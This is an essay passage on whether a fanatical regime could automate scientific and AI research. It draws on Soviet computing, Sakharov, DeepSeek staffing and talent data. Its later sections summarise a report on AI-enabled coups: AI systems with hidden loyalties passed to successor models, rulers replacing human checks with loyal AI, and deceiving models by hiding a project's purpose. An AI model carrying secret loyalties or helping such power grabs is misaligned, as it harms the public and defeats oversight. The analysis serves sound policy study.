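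Published science, mostly from before language models existed, shows a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, about 311,000 of which used AI. A program mapped the papers so that those on similar subjects were close together. By this measure, batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that built on the same non-AI study. Individual scientists who used AI, though, published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not.

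A difference of under 5% is not large, and Hao and colleagues, whose study *Nature* later accepted, say they cannot fully establish that AI caused it. They also left out computer science, the field that matters most for automated AI research. Their analysis suggests that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. In a closed regime, those would largely be the subjects the state chose to measure.

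AI can also broaden research by supplying data that scientists lacked. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with already known structures. They found no such shift so far in early drug development. But people chose the problem AlphaFold works on, and biologists had wanted to predict protein shapes for decades before DeepMind's researchers started trying.

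### What a regime adds

A fanatical regime would add its own restrictions, starting with forbidden questions. In the early 1950s, Soviet publications denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a pseudoscience. The government kept building computers for weapons work, but comparing a computer to a brain was risky until the mid-1950s. Such a ban also discourages research on related questions, because scientists can't be sure what it covers. An AI agent with an exact list of banned topics might avoid fewer permitted questions, unless its censorship spread to related subjects, as it did in the small model that Naseh and colleagues trained.

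Leaders also have favourite theories. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, supported the World Ice Theory, which held that ice was the basic substance of the universe, and his research institute employed a meteorologist to forecast the weather with it. With AI agents, Himmler could have had a thousand such meteorologists at little cost. They would have produced far more papers, and if they had tried enough ways of comparing the theory with the weather, some would have found a match by chance.

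Finally, a regime that plans research centrally may put everyone on the same approach. Suppose ten laboratories each pursue a different approach, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89%. If a ministry orders all ten to pursue the same approach, the chance is 20%, or a bit more because ten laboratories can pursue it more thoroughly. Relying on a single approach is less risky when somebody else has already shown that it works.

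### The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

When the Soviet Union reorganised its computer industry in the late 1960s, it chose a design that already worked elsewhere. Its factories made several families of computers that could not run one another's programs, and there was too little software for any of them. In 1964 IBM had announced the System/360, a range of small and large machines that could run the same programs. By the end of 1969, the Soviet government had decided to copy the System/360 for its own main range, which it would develop with its Eastern European allies. Sergei Lebedev, the designer of the BESM-6, the leading Soviet computer of the time, opposed this. Some of his colleagues wanted to work with the British company ICL instead.

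The decision gave Soviet users access to IBM's operating systems and many existing programs, and factories in several countries could make compatible machines. But copying still took a great deal of engineering. The machines imitated how the System/360 functioned but were not exact copies of its parts, as *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (Davis and Goodman, 1978) describes.

The first Soviet IBM-style computers appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the System/370, and later Soviet models kept following IBM's. Several domestic lines of civilian computers ended. Their designers got better at working out what IBM had done but had less practice in deciding what to do next. The choice to follow IBM also became hard to reverse, because once thousands of organisations had programs for IBM-style machines, a better design that could not run those programs was of little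 use to them.

It is hard to say how much the Soviet Union lost by copying IBM. Soviet chips and disk drives were worse than American ones, and would have held back a native design too. Some original work also continued, as Lebedev's institute went on to develop the Elbrus computers, largely for military use. The government had practical reasons for copying IBM, since nothing in Marxism favoured it. The case is therefore evidence about the risks of choosing one direction for a whole country, but provides little evidence about dogma.

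### Gatekeepers in open societies

Free countries don't always choose well either. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened in the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published less in those fields, while scientists who had never worked with them published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had formal control over grants or journals when they died, so it seems outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge them rather than blocked by them.

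AI agents would not fear an eminent professor, but they might still defer to one. A model trained on a field's papers would probably have learned the professor's views on what was worth studying, and those views would remain in its training data after the professor died.

AI research has this problem too. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, complains that all the major companies are refining the same transformer technology, and that people who want to try something very different struggle to find a place. He partly blames competition to build the best model, and salaries so high that researchers don't want to risk losing them.

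But Tworek was able to leave OpenAI and look for support elsewhere. Soviet geneticists could work only for the state, which officially rejected genetics in 1948. Lysenko kept much of his power over their subject until his patron, Nikita Khrushchev, was ousted in 1964, and no outsider could start a rival institute in the meantime.

### Trying many directions at once

A regime might not need taste if its AI agents could try everything. This works well when a program can score the results. In one experiment that Kirgis and colleagues list, agents reportedly beat people at finding faster ways to train a small language model. But Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development consists of improving a known score and how much requires the open-ended research that their agents failed at.

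Small-scale tests can make up for much poor judgement. Suppose the weaker laboratory's AI proposes 4,000 ideas, of which 200 are distinct and ten would work. The laboratory first tries all 200 on small models. If this rough test passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, eight good ideas and 38 bad ones go on to a full test. The screening raises the success rate of full tests from 5% to about 17%, nearly the rate at the laboratory with good taste.

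The duplicates do little harm, because 46 full tests would keep the 800 chips busy for more than two years. A laboratory with far more chips would run out of ideas sooner. But the laboratory with good taste can use small models too. If one in five of its ideas is good initially, half of its full tests will then succeed, so it still finds about three times as many improvements as the weaker laboratory.

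The method fails if small tests are misleading. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, so a test on very small models would have understated it. If good and bad ideas pass the small test at the same rate, the weaker laboratory is back to 5%. The agents also cannot test an idea that none of them proposes. Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle needed many people watching for different openings, and a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same opening.

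Broad search also has a political advantage. A test that takes an hour doesn't need a minister's approval, so agents could quietly try ideas the regime dislikes, and nobody would have to defend the ones that failed. But if one of those ideas did well, somebody would have to ask to use all the chips for 18 days and explain why.

### Following the leader

A regime can also copy research directions that have worked in other countries, which spares it most of the failed experiments. It can learn which approaches work even from a company that keeps its methods secret. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning and did not explain the training in detail, but the model's performance showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, four months later. DeepSeek had capable researchers, though, and a regime that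 had driven out its own would probably need longer.

A regime that copies the AI industry's research choices also copies its mistakes. If Tworek is right that the industry has neglected alternatives to the transformer, the regime will neglect them too, and will change direction only after somebody else does.

The leader's research choices may also be wrong for a country with different resources. A regime with too few chips for methods that work best at large scale, for example, would have to choose its own direction.

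North Korea faced a choice like this with textiles. Most synthetic fibres come from oil, which it lacks, but it has the coal and limestone needed to make vinalon, a fibre that the chemist Ri Sung-gi had helped to invent in Japan in 1939. The country built an industry around it. Using local materials was sensible, but vinalon takes a great deal of electricity to make, and it is stiff and hard to dye. The government had named it "Juche fibre" after the official ideology of self-reliance, which made it awkward to abandon. Production at the main factory stopped in the 1990s, and the government restarted it in 2010.

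## The people a regime would still need

A regime with automated research would still need people to check results, decide which ideas should get all its computer chips, and fix the AI agents' mistakes. It might need only fifty such people instead of several thousand researchers. That number is arbitrary but not absurd, since in the 1990s the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapons designers, although many other people worked on the weapons too.

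### How small a laboratory can be

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a small team can work near the frontier of AI. Outsiders estimated that it had fewer than 200 employees in 2025, compared with 2,000 at ByteDance's Doubao, 3,000 at Anthropic and over 5,000 at OpenAI, according to UDN's *DeepSeek 大徵才 人力將倍增 補齊邁向商業化各項能力*. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek 'clearly not interested' in scaling up* puts the team at 160. DeepSeek doesn't publish its headcount, and the comparison probably makes it look more efficient than it is, because the American companies employ many people to sell and support their products.

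The core group is smaller still. A Hoover Institution analysis of seven DeepSeek papers found that 31 people had co-written all of them, while the total number of authors grew from 223 to 356 in a year. Authors outnumber DeepSeek's estimated employees, perhaps because some had left or worked elsewhere. But the 31 had a couple of hundred colleagues, a large Chinese industry to hire from, and foreign research to build on. Only ten of them are known to have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. An isolated regime would have to find its fifty people without most of these advantages.

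### Fifty people instead of five thousand

A regime could easily afford fifty people. At a million dollars each, they would cost $50 million a year, about as much as the agents they supervised. The regime could house them and their families in one closed town and read everything they wrote.

A regime could also be choosier about loyalty if it had enough candidates. With 500 qualified people for 50 posts, it could reject nine in ten, but with 60 it could reject only one in six and might have to keep some people it distrusted. Choosing for loyalty may also exclude the person who would tell the director that a result is false.

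A smaller group would probably leak less often, but each leak would reveal more. Suppose each expert has a 0.2% chance per year of defecting or passing secrets abroad. In a programme of 5,000 experts, there would be about ten cases a year on average, mostly involving people who know one small part of the work. With fifty experts, the chance of at least one case is about 10% in a year and 63% over ten years, but the person who leaks may know most of the programme.

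Each of the fifty would also be harder to replace. If they were split evenly among ten specialities, each would have five people, and a speciality would lose 40% of its staff if two of them fell out with the director and left. They could demand almost anything that the regime found less harmful than the delay of replacing them. They would rarely need to threaten to leave, since they could stall by saying that a method needed another six months of testing. An official who depended on them to judge results could not easily tell whether that was true. The ruler might ask an AI adviser, but the same fifty people would probably have trained it, so its answer might not be independent.

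A ruler could make it harder for the remaining researchers to refuse jointly by splitting them into groups that never met. But that would also stop them from catching one another's mistakes, which is much of what the regime needs them for. Over time the regime would also run short of successors, because researchers learn to judge experiments partly by doing years of junior work, and AI agents would now be doing that work.

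### What Sakharov's importance bought him

The physicist Andrei Sakharov contributed several key ideas to the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and few scientists have been as valuable to an ideological state. His account in The New York Review of Books suggests that his value gave him very little say over how the state used his work. In 1961 he passed Nikita Khrushchev a note arguing against a new series of nuclear tests. Khrushchev put it in his pocket, and at dinner told the scientists that Sakharov was a good scientist who should leave foreign policy to the specialists.

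The next year Sakharov telephoned his minister and threatened to resign over a large test he considered technically useless. The minister replied, "We're not holding you by the throat", and the test went ahead. By then the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb and other people who could work on it. A threat to resign would presumably have had more effect ten years earlier, but Sakharov still believed in the project then and had no wish to make such a threat.

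Sakharov had more success when the leaders had their own reasons to agree. In 1962 he passed on a friend's suggestion to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and a treaty did so in 1963. He claimed only that his initiative might have helped, and noted that President Eisenhower had proposed something similar earlier. In 1964 he publicly attacked the persecution of geneticists at an Academy of Sciences meeting, which he thought helped improve their situation somewhat.

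In March 1970, Sakharov, Turchin and Medvedev tried to persuade the Soviet leadership that it needed to allow freedom in its own interest. Their *Letter from leading Soviet academicians* (1970) argued that the economy had become too complex for a few people at the top to run, however much they knew. It now depended on millions of people exchanging information and ideas. But the state kept bad news secret, distrusted critical minds, and promoted people who professed devotion to the party over those with skill and integrity. Even the leaders received incomplete and smoothed-over reports.

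The letter linked this to a technological lag that was worst in the newest industries. The Soviet Union led the United States in coal mining, was ten years behind in chemistry, and had hundreds of times less computing power. The letter argued that the country needed its educated people more than ever and that a rift with them "could only be described as suicidal", as translated in the underground bulletin Chronicle of Current Events' *Samizdat update, April 1970 (13.9)* (1970).

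In their letter, the three men wrote that giving this freedom to selected individuals would not be enough, which counts against the plan for fifty experts. Someone who believed in automation could reply that AI agents would now supply the ideas that used to require millions of people, but the agents could not supply the facts that frightened people were hiding. The three men were at least as concerned about those facts.

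The lag was real, but the diagnosis is open to question. Central planning seems to explain the lag at least as well as censorship does, though the authors insisted that socialism was not to blame. China later grew very quickly under a party that freed markets much more than speech.

The government did not take the advice. The Andrei Sakharov Foundation's *56th anniversary of Letter of the Three* (2026) reports that the authorities responded with searches and harassment, that the historian Roy Medvedev lost his job, and that the physicist Valentin Turchin had to leave the country. Sakharov sent Leonid Brezhnev another memorandum in March 1971. The Chronicle of Current Events' *Sakharov's "Memorandum", June 1972 (26.17)* (1972) reports that he published it fifteen months later, having received no answer.

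The Soviet government removed Sakharov from secret work in August 1968, after his essay on intellectual freedom appeared abroad. In January 1980, after he protested against the invasion of Afghanistan, the government stripped him of his awards and sent him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, for almost seven years. A draft decree in the Bukovsky Archive's *8 January 1980 (Pb 177/X) Sakharov* mentions possible criminal charges, but according to the American Institute of Physics' *Exile in Gorky 1980-1986*, the Politburo "did not dare to arrest him".

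Sakharov's importance did protect him to some extent. The less famous astrophysicist Kronid Lyubarsky got five years in prison for passing around forbidden writings. But by 1980 the government had managed without Sakharov's weapons work for more than eleven years, so it can hardly have spared him because it needed him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Silencing Sakharov* attributed the government's long hesitation to his standing in the Academy and the respect he had at home and abroad. Fifty experts whose names were secret would have no such reputation, and no foreign colleagues would campaign for them.

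He may still have had some influence. The American Institute of Physics thinks it likely that his example gradually affected people in the Communist elite, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the later 1980s resembled some of the letter's proposals. His influence is hard to test because Gorbachev had many other reasons for reform.

The Soviet Union suffered for ignoring its scientists. Sakharov later wrote, in a passage on Sakharov.space, that the country was dropping out of the scientific revolution and becoming its parasite, taking many ideas from the West years or even decades late. A regime that downloads open-weight models is in a similar position, but it lags by months, so ignoring its own scientists would harm it less.

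### A ruler who needs nobody

The Soviet government could do without Sakharov, but it still needed physicists. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen if a ruler could do without everyone. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. AI that surpassed the best human experts and could control robots could do all their jobs while being loyal to one person. The ruler could then replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

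The report is mainly about seizing power, and its argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. But research might be among the first kinds of work the argument applied to. Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research because the companies would gain a lot from faster progress and face few obstacles. Soldiers would probably be harder to replace, because that would require robots as well as software.

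Sakharov's experience suggests that replacing researchers with AI would remove only a weak check on an established dictatorship. It could remove a much stronger check in a democracy that was turning into a dictatorship, where researchers can still resign together, speak to the press or find another employer. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could develop new weapons without any human workers who might expose the project. A rich state that turned fanatical would benefit most from this.

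The report also describes a danger for the ruler. Someone could build an AI system that appeared to serve its owner while secretly working for another person, and that system could pass its loyalty on to the models it helped to build. In 2025 this would have been very hard to hide in a prominent system, partly because it would have taken so much technical work. Automation reduces the number of people who would have to take part in the plot.

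As machines took over more of their work, the remaining experts would have less power to pressure a regime by going on strike, but they would train the machines and could give them a hidden loyalty. A ruler who feared this would want a second group of experts to audit the first, and would then have to trust the second group. Using a downloaded foreign model to avoid relying on his own scientists would not solve the problem, because that model might have a hidden loyalty too.

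### Whether an AI would refuse

Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make AI follow the law and ethical norms, and don't expect it to be slavishly loyal by default. They recommend that AI research systems refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into models or bypass security. If most models behaved this way, they might take over part of the role that reluctant officials and soldiers have played.

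Their recommendations are for democracies, however. A fanatical regime would have no reason to want an AI that refused its orders, and it can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Refusals also depend on the developer's rules, and a model can refuse to help a government's opponents. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused many requests to write code for Falun Gong, which is banned in China.

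Deceiving an AI may be easier than retraining it. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI systems usually know less about their situation than people do, and that their owners can lie to them about recent events. A regime could divide a weapons project into harmless-looking tasks and give the AI a false description of each. Governments have hidden the purpose of a project from human staff too, but people can share what they know with each other outside work.

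People also differ in what they will tolerate. In a group of fifty, one person may object, and the others will know that somebody did. Copies of one model tend to respond alike to the same order, so a ruler can try it on one copy in private, retrain the model if it refuses, and delete the record. If he couldn't train the refusal away, his whole workforce would stop at once. But the refusal would have to survive retraining by someone with full control of the model, which is much harder than refusing a customer's request.

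A fanatical regime is more likely to be refused if it rents a model, because the company that owns the model can cut off access and the regime can't retrain it. The regime would therefore be wise to accept a weaker model that it could run and alter itself.

### What companies and governments do about talent

DeepSeek, one of the companies that know most about automated research, is hiring more people, whereas we would expect it to hire fewer researchers if they no longer mattered. In June 2026 it announced that it would at least double the staff of every department (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments*, 2026). Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* (2026) reported another round of vacancies in September, and the company was still expanding rapidly in late October (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring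 as it maps out new growth plans*, 2026).

This is decent evidence that people are still useful alongside agents. It is weaker evidence about research, because the September posts were for engineers to build backend systems and computing infrastructure for agents. One Chinese outlet that UDN cites also thinks the company wants to fill gaps between basic models and commercial products. DeepSeek may also be spending on people partly because American export controls limit the chips it can buy. Its hiring in 2026 does not mean it expects to need the same people in 2030.

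China's government evidently thinks its AI researchers matter. It has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, carried by The Straits Times). Business Standard reported that by late September the rule covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the restrictions affect.

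Separate regulations, in force since 15 September, allow the authorities to stop people from leaving China if they consider them a danger to "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that such terms are vague and easy to adjust (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

China may be limiting some of these people's travel to keep secrets from a rival, not because it needs them for its own research. A government would still have that reason to hold on to scientists if machines did all the research, so automation could make them less useful to a regime without making it more willing to let them go. Both Bloomberg reports point out that the limits could backfire, since engineers who want an international career may leave before they become important enough to restrict.

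The best recent data on where AI researchers work come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment's China centre published in September 2026. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, about 40% of the total. They assigned each author to the country of their first degree and compared that with where the author works now.

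| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those graduates who work in China | 57% | 69% |

China still loses more researchers than it gains, with a net loss of 1,729 people in the sample. Multiplying the last two rows for 2025 shows that graduates of Chinese universities who work in China make up about 39% of all authors, and those who work abroad about 18%. Nearly everyone who does this research in China therefore took a first degree there. China keeps more of its own people than it used to but attracts few from elsewhere.

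The earlier figure, that over 70% of Chinese doctoral students stay in the United States, includes only people who had moved there, while Carnegie also counts those who never left China.

The survey method may explain part of the change since 2022. The earlier edition used a much smaller sample, and both editions count only people who publish. If American companies now keep more of their research secret, some of their best people will have dropped out of the data.

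Ma and Yang suggest that more Chinese graduates stay because China's AI industry offers them more jobs and American visa rules have made it harder to leave. The recent travel limits can hardly explain the change, because the data are from 2025 and the limits on private companies' staff came later.

This is evidence against the claim that repression drives talent away. China kept a larger share of its researchers without becoming freer, and its 69% is higher than Europe's 60%, though well below South Korea's 77% and the United States' 89%. Jobs, money and visas seem to matter more to most AI researchers than political freedom does. But the figures don't show how many would have stayed in a freer China, so repression may still push some people out.

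But China mostly represses political dissent, and it pays AI researchers well to find out what works. It does not dismiss them for their ancestry, as Nazi Germany did, or tell them which results their experiments must have. The Carnegie data are therefore a poor guide to how many researchers would stay under a government that did either. They are also of little use for understanding a small, isolated regime such as North Korea, which does not let its researchers leave.
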